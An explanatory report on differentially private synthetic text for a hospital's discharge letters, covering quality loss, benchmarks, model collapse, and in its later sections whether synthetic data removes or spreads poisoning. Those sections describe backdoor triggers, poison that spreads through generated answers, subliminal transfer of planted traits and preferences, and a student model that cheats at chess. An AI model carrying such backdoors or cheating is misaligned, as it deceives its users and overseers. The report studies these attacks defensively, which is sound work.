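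Other measures examine the writing itself. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned five open models on three collections at several privacy budgets and gave detailed results for three of the models. One collection contains interviews about how someone died, averaging 180 tokens. Without DP, the synthetic interviews averaged 184 to 203 tokens, depending on the model. At ε = 1, they averaged 31 to 105. The paper reports that text across the three collections became at least 77% shorter, but that figure comes from dividing the longer length by the shorter one. A ratio of 1.77 means the text became 43% shorter.

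Grammar declined less. Çano and Habernal scored it as one minus the number of errors per token, averaged over sentences. The real interviews scored 0.69, the synthetic ones without DP 0.60 to 0.68, and those at ε = 1 between 0.52 and 0.60. Book summaries written by people scored only 0.26, so the error checker must flag a lot that readers would accept, and the scores are useful only for comparison. The share of distinct word pairs also fell, from 0.42 in the real interviews to between 0.33 and 0.37 at ε = 1. Shorter texts have less room for repetition, so the real loss of variety may be greater.

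Yet classifiers trained on these short, clumsy interviews identified the cause of death with 84% to 87% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 89% for classifiers trained on real data. The task was easy because more than 95% of the interviews contain the name of the cause. Recognising a book's genre from its summary was much harder, with 227 possible genres that the summaries rarely include by name. Accuracy on this task was 47% with real data, 31% to 40% with synthetic data generated without DP, and only 9% or 10% at ε = 1.

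### Results on specialist records

Sun and colleagues' average F1 scores, for classifiers tested on real records, were:

| Records | Real data | Commonest answer | Fine-tuning without DP | DP fine-tuning, ε = 4 | Aug-PE, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,301 short texts from cancer research | 71.6 | 9.1 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| 620 discharge summaries | 73.1 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
| 5,102 posts on drug side effects | 80.7 | 41.8 | 69.5 | 41.6 | 62.1 |
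| 3,876 items of financial news | 76.8 | 41.1 | 62.7 | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| 7,999 refugee cases | 64.9 | 51.4 | 60.2 | 34.8 | 49.3 |

DP fine-tuning did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of the five collections. The result on the discharge summaries looks discouraging for the hospital, but 620 summaries are very few for training a generator, and even fine-tuning without DP barely worked on them.

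*SynBench*, a later benchmark with nine collections, includes a fairer comparison for the hospital, using 4,971 discharge summaries from MIMIC, a database of American hospital records. One medical classifier scored 76.5 after training on the real summaries and 62.1 after training on synthetic ones from a model fine-tuned with DP at ε = 1. Random guessing scored 48.8, so the synthetic summaries kept about 48% of the benefit. At ε = 2, the classifier still scored 61.0, although the MAUVE score, which measures resemblance to real text, had dropped from 0.96 without DP to 0.01. A hospital that judged the summaries by resemblance alone would therefore have rejected a usable training set.

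Stricter privacy did not consistently lower scores in *SynBench*. *SynBench* suggests that the DP programs may not provide the protection claimed for them, or that strong privacy need not reduce usefulness much. Chance could also explain the result. With the 620 discharge summaries, DP fine-tuning scored an average of 53.2 at ε = 4 and 57.1 at the stricter ε = 0.5, and the extra noise is unlikely to have improved the generated summaries. Larger generators did not consistently raise scores either.

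### Why familiar benchmarks flatter a generator

The generators in the papers that Ochs and Habernal reexamined may have been pretrained on the test reviews, which would inflate their results. A hospital's letters have never been public, so the same generator may do much worse on them.

*SynBench* measured overlap with pretraining data by searching an open collection for exact matches. Overlap correlated only weakly with better synthetic text, at 0.3 for usefulness and 0.2 for resemblance, and the second correlation could easily be due to chance. The paper calls the relationship strong, which these numbers don't support. The true relationship could be stronger or weaker, because the open collection was a substitute for the generator's training data, which its developer has not published.

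Ma and Rajtmajer compared generators on medical abstracts and on Reddit posts about financial hardship, most of which were newer than the training data of some of the models they used. They measured how often a small model trained on the synthetic text correctly predicted the next token of real text. Without DP noise, Aug-PE with GPT-4o-mini scored 35.8% on the abstracts and 19.9% on the posts. With GPT-3.5, it scored 34.4% and 31.7%, so the newness of the posts can't fully explain the larger gap with GPT-4o-mini.

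*ContinuousBench* was designed to remove this advantage, along with two others. Many standard tasks, such as telling a positive film review from a negative one, are so easy that a model needs no training to do them. Researchers also often use a strong generator and test a weaker model on its output, so the weaker model may improve by learning from the stronger one instead of from the private records. *ContinuousBench* therefore uses the same base model for both jobs and asks about facts that the model can't already know. One collection describes invented creatures, and the other contains news from after the model's training. Each has about 200,000 training records, and about 200 or more of them support each answer, so a DP method could in principle learn it. A model with 4 billion parameters answered this share of the questions correctly:

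| Further training | Invented creatures | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic records without DP | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text generated without differential privacy (DP) passed on nearly all the facts. Adding DP removed them, even with a privacy budget far too loose to protect anyone. On the news questions, the model did worse after training on the ε = 10 text than with no training. The MAUVE score for the creature text fell only from 0.83 to 0.73, so someone comparing the collections by style would have noticed little difference.

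The facts seem to be lost during the generator's training. When the researchers skipped the synthetic text and fine-tuned the tested model with DP on the real records, it did only slightly better. They suspect gradient clipping is the cause, because names and numbers are hard to predict and so produce the large gradients that clipping reduces most, but they have not tested this.

A fact as common as those in the creature test would appear in about 50 of the hospital's 50,000 letters. More common facts have a better chance. On the news questions, DP text began to help only when about 600 records supported an answer.

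### Newer methods

Pang and colleagues report a much smaller gap at ε = 1. They generated synthetic medical abstracts with guided diffusion, trained a small model on them and tested how often it correctly predicted the next token of real abstracts. Its accuracy was 32.7% to 32.9%, compared with 34.6% after training on real abstracts. Accuracy was about 25% when the synthetic abstracts came from DP fine-tuning of the same diffusion models, and 20% to 22% when they came from private evolution.

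Part of that lead comes from the choice of generator. DP fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large, the older model normally used for this test, had already reached 31.1%. The abstracts predate the diffusion models, so they may have been in the models' pretraining data. Pang and colleagues therefore added a collection of peer reviews published after the models' release and trained classifiers to predict each review's score. With one diffusion model, their method scored 24.9 in macro-F1, against 20.1 for DP fine-tuning. With the other, the two methods were effectively tied, at 28.7 for theirs and 29.2 for DP fine-tuning.

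Their accuracy on the abstracts was almost identical at ε = 1, 2 and 4, so privacy noise was not the main obstacle. The method passes on only the general subject of groups of records, so a larger privacy budget can't restore the details it leaves out. Predicting the next token mostly tests style and common phrases, so a score near that of real data doesn't contradict *ContinuousBench*.

Ma and Rajtmajer's method also beat Aug-PE on most of their next-token tests, by as much as 13 percentage points on the Reddit posts. But the tests used no DP noise, and their privacy guarantee covers only the choice among summaries, so the comparison can't show that the gap has narrowed at a given ε.

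### Rare conditions and small groups

If 50 of the hospital's 50,000 letters concern a rare muscle disease, a classifier that misses all of them can still be 99.9% accurate. The hospital would need a separate score for those patients, but it might not have enough data to calculate one. If it set aside a tenth of its patients for testing, the test set would contain about five letters on the disease.

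The noise that hides individuals also removes most of what a generator could learn about a group this small. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, cite research in which DP synthetic text worked worse for critical subgroups despite its formal guarantee. Çano and Habernal cite findings that DP training can also increase a model's bias against protected groups. Some distortions come from the generator's pretraining rather than from DP. Lin and colleagues mention a study of French clinical cases in which language models wrote about too many male patients when the prompt didn't specify a sex. A heart-attack classifier trained on such cases could work less well for women.

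### Facts that belong together

A synthetic collection can pass a check of how often each fact appears and still combine the facts wrongly. Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients have kidney disease, and exactly those patients get a lower dose of a drug. A generator that learned the two percentages but not the connection would give the lower dose to 10% of patients at random. Only 1% of its letters would describe a kidney patient on the lower dose, and 90% of its kidney patients would get the higher dose, which could harm them.

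Longer records contain more of these connections and are harder to learn with DP. The discharge summaries and refugee cases in Sun and colleagues' tests averaged about 2,000 tokens or more, and neither method produced much of value from them at ε = 4. One reason is that long records use more memory, so training has to use smaller batches, in which the noise is larger relative to the signal.

### Histories over time

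Lin and colleagues tried to create whole synthetic case histories. They used 62,901 notes on 1,681 clients of an American housing agency to make 3,137 synthetic notes on 87 invented clients. Models running on the team's own computers extracted facts from the real notes, learned how those facts change from one note to the next, and sampled new histories. GPT-5.2 then turned the histories into prose, using a few real notes with the names removed as style examples. The method has no differential privacy guarantee.

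They then checked how many real clients had a synthetic counterpart with a similar history. For clients with only one note, the synthetic set covered 26.3%, close to the 31.7% covered by a real sample of the same size. For clients with several notes, it covered 4.3%, compared with 18.6% for a real sample, so it missed most of the variety in how people's situations develop.

The notes still worked fairly well as training data for a simpler task. A classifier trained on them to identify a client's main need had a macro-F1 of 0.438 on real notes, 83% of the 0.528 achieved by training on real data. Notes that GPT-5.2 wrote from a one-line prompt reached 51%, but there were far fewer of them. With equal numbers of notes, the lead shrank to five percentage points, 56% against 51%. The same software labelled the real notes and supplied the facts for the synthetic ones, which may have favoured the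 synthetic notes. But the 83% figure was almost unchanged, at 84%, on 250 notes that one of the researchers labelled by hand.

Eight social workers reviewed samples of synthetic notes. All eight would use such notes to train new staff but not in work with real clients. Seven mistook a short synthetic note for a real one, so an experienced reader's impression is a poor test of whether a note is real.

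### Invented and exact details

Generators can also contradict the facts they are supposed to express. In Lin and colleagues' notes, an automatic judge found that the prose contradicted 3.8% of the facts it should have contained. If a discharge letter had 20 such facts and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one contradiction would be

1 − (1 − 0.038)²⁰ ≈ 54%

The judge may be wrong in either direction, since nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. It also didn't check the prose for added claims that had no basis in the facts.

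*ContinuousBench* also tested facts that appeared in only one record, which differential privacy (DP) is meant to hide. Models trained on DP synthetic text did no better on these facts than models without that training. Even a model trained on the real records answered only 5% of these questions correctly, so a doctor could not rely on it to recall the details of a particular patient's letter either.

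### What the hospital could use synthetic letters for

Software testing is the least demanding use of synthetic letters. When the hospital tests whether a new records system can import 50,000 letters, search them and display a long list of drugs, a wrong dose does no harm as long as the letters never mix with real ones. The test letters should include awkward cases, such as missing dates. A generator that favours typical text may not produce these, but staff could add them by hand.

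Training the follow-up classifier is also reasonable, because the hospital can test it on real letters before anyone relies on it. The drafting model from the original plan could learn the standard format from synthetic letters, but it would have to take each patient's facts from the real record, and a doctor would have to check the draft.

Synthetic letters are a poor basis for counting patients with a rare complication or deciding whether a dose is safe. Researchers can use them to write and debug such an analysis, then have hospital staff run the finished program on the real records. Lin and colleagues say their synthetic notes also need validation on real data before any operational use. The US Census Bureau has offered this check to researchers using a synthetic file of survey answers and earnings, rerunning their programs on the confidential records. Statistics from the real letters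 can reveal something about patients, so the hospital has to check the results before releasing them.

### Google and Apple

Google uses synthetic text to improve Gboard, its phone keyboard. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) describe prompting a language model to turn public web text into phone conversations and to invent messages, such as those in a chat with family. Google then uses this text to pretrain the small models that suggest the next word. Their accuracy was 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than after pretraining on ordinary web text. An accuracy of 10%, for example, would rise to about 12.3%.

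This is a measured result, but it doesn't show how much DP reduces the usefulness of generated text, because the generator used no private data. The advantage became slight after the models had trained with DP on users' real typing. Xu and Zhang call that later training "still critical".

Google uses private data to guide the synthetic text for Gboard's proofreading feature. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model create pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. They then gave some pairs more weight in training, using scores from a small model trained with DP on users' typing. They chose the weights by learning which scores predicted the results of live tests with users. Xu and Zhang say the reweighted data improves the proofreading model but give no figure. Google Research's *Protecting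 users with differentially private synthetic training data* also lists safe content classification among the company's uses of DP synthetic data.

Apple uses a method similar to private evolution for email features. It generates many synthetic emails and sends their embeddings to the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of the user's recent emails and reports which synthetic email is closest, adding noise to hide the individual choice. Apple learns only which synthetic emails are chosen most often overall, and uses these to train or test its models. Apple says this is in use in beta software, but its description includes neither an ε nor any measure of how much the features improved.

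These companies have far more users than the hospital has patients, so noise distorts their counts far less. The hospital can't judge from their success how well DP would work on its own collection.

### Training repeatedly on generated text

If the hospital trained each year's generator only on the previous year's synthetic letters, rare cases would gradually disappear and errors would accumulate. If one letter in 50,000 describes a particular disease, even a generator that reproduces that rate perfectly has a 37% chance of producing no such case in a new set of 50,000 letters. A generator trained on that set could not reintroduce the disease.

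Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found this kind of decline in language models and simpler systems, which has become known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that it depends on throwing the old data away. In a simple model of prediction, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If developers keep the real data and add each new synthetic set to it, the error stays below

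1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times that of the first model. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

The two results are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about which situation is realistic and how much generated text a model can tolerate. Çano and Habernal cite a study in which repeated fine-tuning on synthetic text reduced the variety of the language. Lin and colleagues cite signs of collapse in models pretrained only on textbook-style synthetic text.

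The remedy can conflict with privacy, because an organisation may have made synthetic records so that it could delete the real ones. A hospital that keeps its letters for medical reasons can train each new generator on them, though each training run uses more of its privacy budget. A company that received only the synthetic letters can't do this, so it should at least keep the set it received and avoid replacing it with text from its own models.

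## Whether synthetic data removes poison or spreads it

A hospital that generates synthetic letters to protect its patients may also remove poison from the data. Experiments have found that this works for only some kinds of poison. A language model that rewrites a document in good prose will usually drop a string of random characters or an odd trigger word. A generator trained on many letters learns mostly what they have in common, so a few poisoned letters should have little influence, especially if differential privacy (DP) limits what it can learn from each.

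### What rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to rephrase messy web pages before pretraining. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this. They planted four kinds of poison in web documents that had already passed quality filters, using 257 to 310 documents for each kind. They then split the documents into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

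| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Share of documents that still had it |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a trigger, answered with random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Question with a trigger, then the same question word for word | Repeated wording | 1.0% |
| Harmful request with a trigger, and a harmful answer | Trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
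| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of a text and change the wording. It can therefore remove poison made of random characters, which have no meaning to keep, or of word-for-word repetition, which looks like a mistake. But when the poison is a claim, such as "Boeing is more reliable than Airbus", a faithful paraphrase preserves it. A more careful rewriting model would probably preserve more of these claims.

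Rewriting therefore makes some attacks much harder than others. By the earlier estimate, an attacker has to try about 190,000 web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. If the developer also rewrites every document, the attacker has to try about 16 million pages to plant the random characters, but only about 290,000 to plant a false claim.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the most successful backdoor poison stated a rule in ordinary prose, and its trigger was also ordinary text rather than an odd string. Graf and colleagues did not test this kind of poison, but paraphrasing would remove little of it.

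The hospital would have the same problem if it rewrote outside medical guidance before adding it to its retrieval source. Rewriting might remove the copied question that PoisonedRAG uses to get its passages retrieved. But the false statement would remain, and in Zou and colleagues' tests the attack often worked without the copied question.

### When a generator leaves poison behind

A model can learn poisoned content without repeating it in the text it generates. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), Liang, Ye and colleagues poisoned 2% of a model's fine-tuning data, asked the model ordinary questions and searched its answers for the planted content. A standard backdoor worked on 86% to 100% of requests containing the trigger, but its content appeared in at most 0.15% of the answers to ordinary questions. The highest rate for any conventional poison was 1.1%, for a false value of the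 mathematical constant e.

The poison rarely spread because few of the questions were about the poisoned topics. Liang and colleagues checked the questions in several public datasets and found that at most 0.24% concerned those topics. They argue that adding more poison wouldn't help the attacker, because the attacker can't choose the questions that someone else will use to generate synthetic data.

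This is much less reassuring for the hospital, whose synthetic letters cover the same subjects as its real ones. Suppose 3,000 genuine letters prescribe five weeks of blood thinners after a hip replacement, and an attacker adds 250 that prescribe one week. A generator that reproduces these proportions will write "one week" in about 8% of its hip replacement letters. It may also reproduce a trigger, because it writes whole letters instead of answering someone else's questions. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on a similar tendency of poisoned models to repeat their poisoned examples.

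Liang and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads through unrelated questions. It hides the planted text inside otherwise ordinary answers, so the model learns to insert it almost anywhere. With the most effective placement, poisoning 2% of the original data led to planted text in 62% to 88% of the synthetic answers. Models trained on those answers were about as badly affected as the original poisoned model.

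Making poison spread through synthetic data can weaken the backdoor. One backdoor that makes a model refuse requests worked 100% of the time in its standard form but 58% of the time in the spreading form. Splitting the poison evenly between the two forms restored the 100% rate and still put planted text in 79% of the synthetic answers.

A filter that looked for sudden changes in perplexity caught 87% of examples when the planted text was inserted at random places, but only 29% when the text was better placed and a language model had smoothed the transitions around it. The filter also flagged 14% of clean examples. The synthetic output should be easier to check, because counting repeated sentences would reveal one that appears in most of the hospital's letters. An attacker could avoid this by settling for the sentence appearing in far fewer letters.

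### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard answers containing anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often starts naming owls as its favourite animal.

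Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when the teacher and student started as the same model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small set of changes d. These alter its outputs on the training inputs by about J d, where J records how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student takes a training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by η Jᵀ J d. The overlap between this step and the teacher's changes is

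d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher's changes, whether the training inputs are about owls or numbers. The calculation doesn't apply to a student that started with different parameters, because its J is different.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues attribute it to LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions placed before the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% when they removed those instructions.

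Feng and colleagues confirmed that LoRA makes a large difference to whether a trait passes on, but found that it isn't essential. With 25,800 number sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. With 500,000 sequences, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Generating extra letters as DP synthetic data uses none of the privacy budget, but if the generator has a hidden trait, the extra letters could make that trait more likely to pass on.

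Using different models for the teacher and student reduces transfer, but may not prevent it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer in either direction between an OLMo and a Qwen model. Using a million number sequences from a Qwen model, Feng and colleagues got a Llama student to name cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student.

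Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many teacher-student pairs of small models. They counted the training runs in which the student's preference for an animal rose above that of every control model. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the median increase in the probability of the preferred animal was 35 percentage points. When they came from different model families, it happened in 14% of runs, and the median increase was 2.5 points.

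Behaviour more serious than a liking for owls can pass on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when there was a female name and never when there was a male one. In another test, a student cheated in 58% of its computer chess games, up from 11% before training.

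Both students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities, which contain more information than the finished text. A hospital that fine-tunes on synthetic letters would normally use only the text. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on the backdoor through text alone, but used 4.5 million sequences.

These results mean that generating synthetic letters can introduce poison even when the original letters are clean. If the hospital downloads a sabotaged model and uses it to rewrite its records, the output may carry traits that the originals lacked. The risk is greatest if the hospital then fine-tunes a clean copy of the same base model on that output.

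### Planted preferences that survived paraphrasing

The attack in *Phantom Transfer* uses ordinary instructions and answers instead of numbers, and it works across model families. The main tests covered four planted preferences (for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom), each in a dataset based on 52,000 instructions. Before fine-tuning, the researchers applied ten defences to the data, plus a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. Nine of the defences tried to find and remove poison, and the tenth had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer.

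The table compares random deletion with paraphrasing. It gives the share of 50 questions, such as "Name your favourite country", that the trained model answered with the planted preference:

| Planted preference | GPT-4.1, random deletion | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini, random deletion | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
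| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut the attack's success by more than half in four of the eight cases, so *Phantom Transfer* understates its effect when it calls the reductions marginal. But seven of the eight models still gave the planted answer at least 22% of the time, while models trained on clean data almost never did. With only 50 questions per test, the apparent increase for the United Kingdom could be due to chance. Another defence, a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, reduced the Stalin preference in GPT-4.1 mini to zero. But it failed on the other three, and a real defender wouldn't have such examples.

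The preference seems to survive because some of it is in the meaning of the text. Feng and colleagues searched the Catholicism data for words such as "grace" and "reverence" and found them in about one in 200 examples. A newer judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of these examples, compared with 2% of the others. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with Gemini, a student named Catholicism about half as often. That was a single run, but it suggests that better judges can weaken the attack without eliminating it. A paraphrase would tend to keep these hints for the same reason that it kept Graf and colleagues' false claims.

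A few altered letters would probably achieve little, because the attack's strength depends on the poisoned share of the data. But if the generator itself has the planted preference, the poisoned share is 100%, because the generator writes all the synthetic letters.

*Phantom Transfer* recommends auditing the trained model as well as the data, but direct questions worked well only for the open preferences. Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the poisoned models about the same scores as a clean one.

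### Poisoned generators and differential privacy

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, poisoned the real data directly and measured the effect on synthetic tables. They used three types of generator and three datasets, one each on income, law students and bank loans. Before training the generators, they flipped the labels of some records, for example from high income to low. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested those classifiers on real records.

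With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by 1% to 5%, depending on the classifier. With 50% flipped, the accuracy of one classifier fell by 44%, but a large drop is to be expected because flipping half of all yes-or-no labels at random leaves them with no information. Liu and colleagues compared these results with synthetic data made from clean records, but did not train classifiers directly on the poisoned records, so we can't tell whether the generators weakened the poison or made it worse.

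None of their generators used DP. No published experiment appears to have poisoned the private data of a DP text generator and measured how much of the poison reaches its output. The proven limit is little help, because it allows k poisoned records to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^(kε).

A rough calculation suggests that coordinated poison could get through DP fine-tuning. In the earlier example, each letter could contribute at most 1 to a training step, and the noise in each step had a standard deviation of 1. One pass through 50,000 letters in batches of 500 takes 100 steps, so the total noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of about √100 = 10. That is enough to hide a single letter, but 250 poisoned letters that all push in the same direction could contribute up to 250.

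Real training may be less favourable to the attacker. In *ContinuousBench*, DP text helped answer questions about recent news only once about 0.3% of the records supported the answer. The 250 poisoned letters are 0.5% of the hospital's collection, so a false claim in them might carry over into the synthetic text. If DP did remove it, equally rare true facts would probably disappear too.

Private evolution should block more kinds of poison, because the real letters vote only on texts a public model has written. That model is very unlikely to produce the attacker's trigger by chance. A letter with one wrong number also has nearly the same embedding as the correct version, so its vote would usually go to the same candidate. But 250 coordinated votes could still change which subjects or treatments appear in the synthetic collection. The public model could also be poisoned, and DP doesn't protect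 against that.

### What the hospital should check

The hospital should check its letters before it generates synthetic ones, because each real letter still has an author, a date and an edit history. These records can expose a letter that someone altered later or a batch that came from one suspicious account, but not a false letter by an authorised doctor. Tracing an error to its source is much harder once the synthetic letters exist, and differential privacy is designed to hide the influence of any single letter.

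The generator needs its own check. Confirming who published the model and that the file matches the original would catch a tampered download, and a backdoor scan might catch a simple trigger. To measure how much poison its process lets through, the hospital could add the name of an invented drug to 250 letters in a separate copy of the collection, run the whole process, and count how often the name appears in the output. This test would show whether the process passes on a visible claim, but not whether the generator has a hidden preference. The results should stay inside the hospital because the test uses the private letters again.

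Checking the output can catch false medical claims, whichever stage introduced them. Pharmacists could compare the doses and durations in the synthetic letters with approved guidance, and software could count repeated sentences to look for the kind of attack Liang and colleagues designed. But Liu and colleagues point out that recipients can't reliably audit synthetic data without access to the real records. Even with that access, a reader probably wouldn't find a preference conveyed by subtle word choices.

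For that, the hospital has to test the finished drafting model. It can ask the model which drug or manufacturer it prefers, then compare the answers with those from the original model and from a model trained on letters from an unrelated generator. A consistent difference would reveal a preference that the earlier checks missed, but this test could still miss a backdoor. The hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the fine-tuning method or adds many more synthetic letters, because Feng and colleagues found that the same data could have almost no effect in one training set-up and a strong effect in another.
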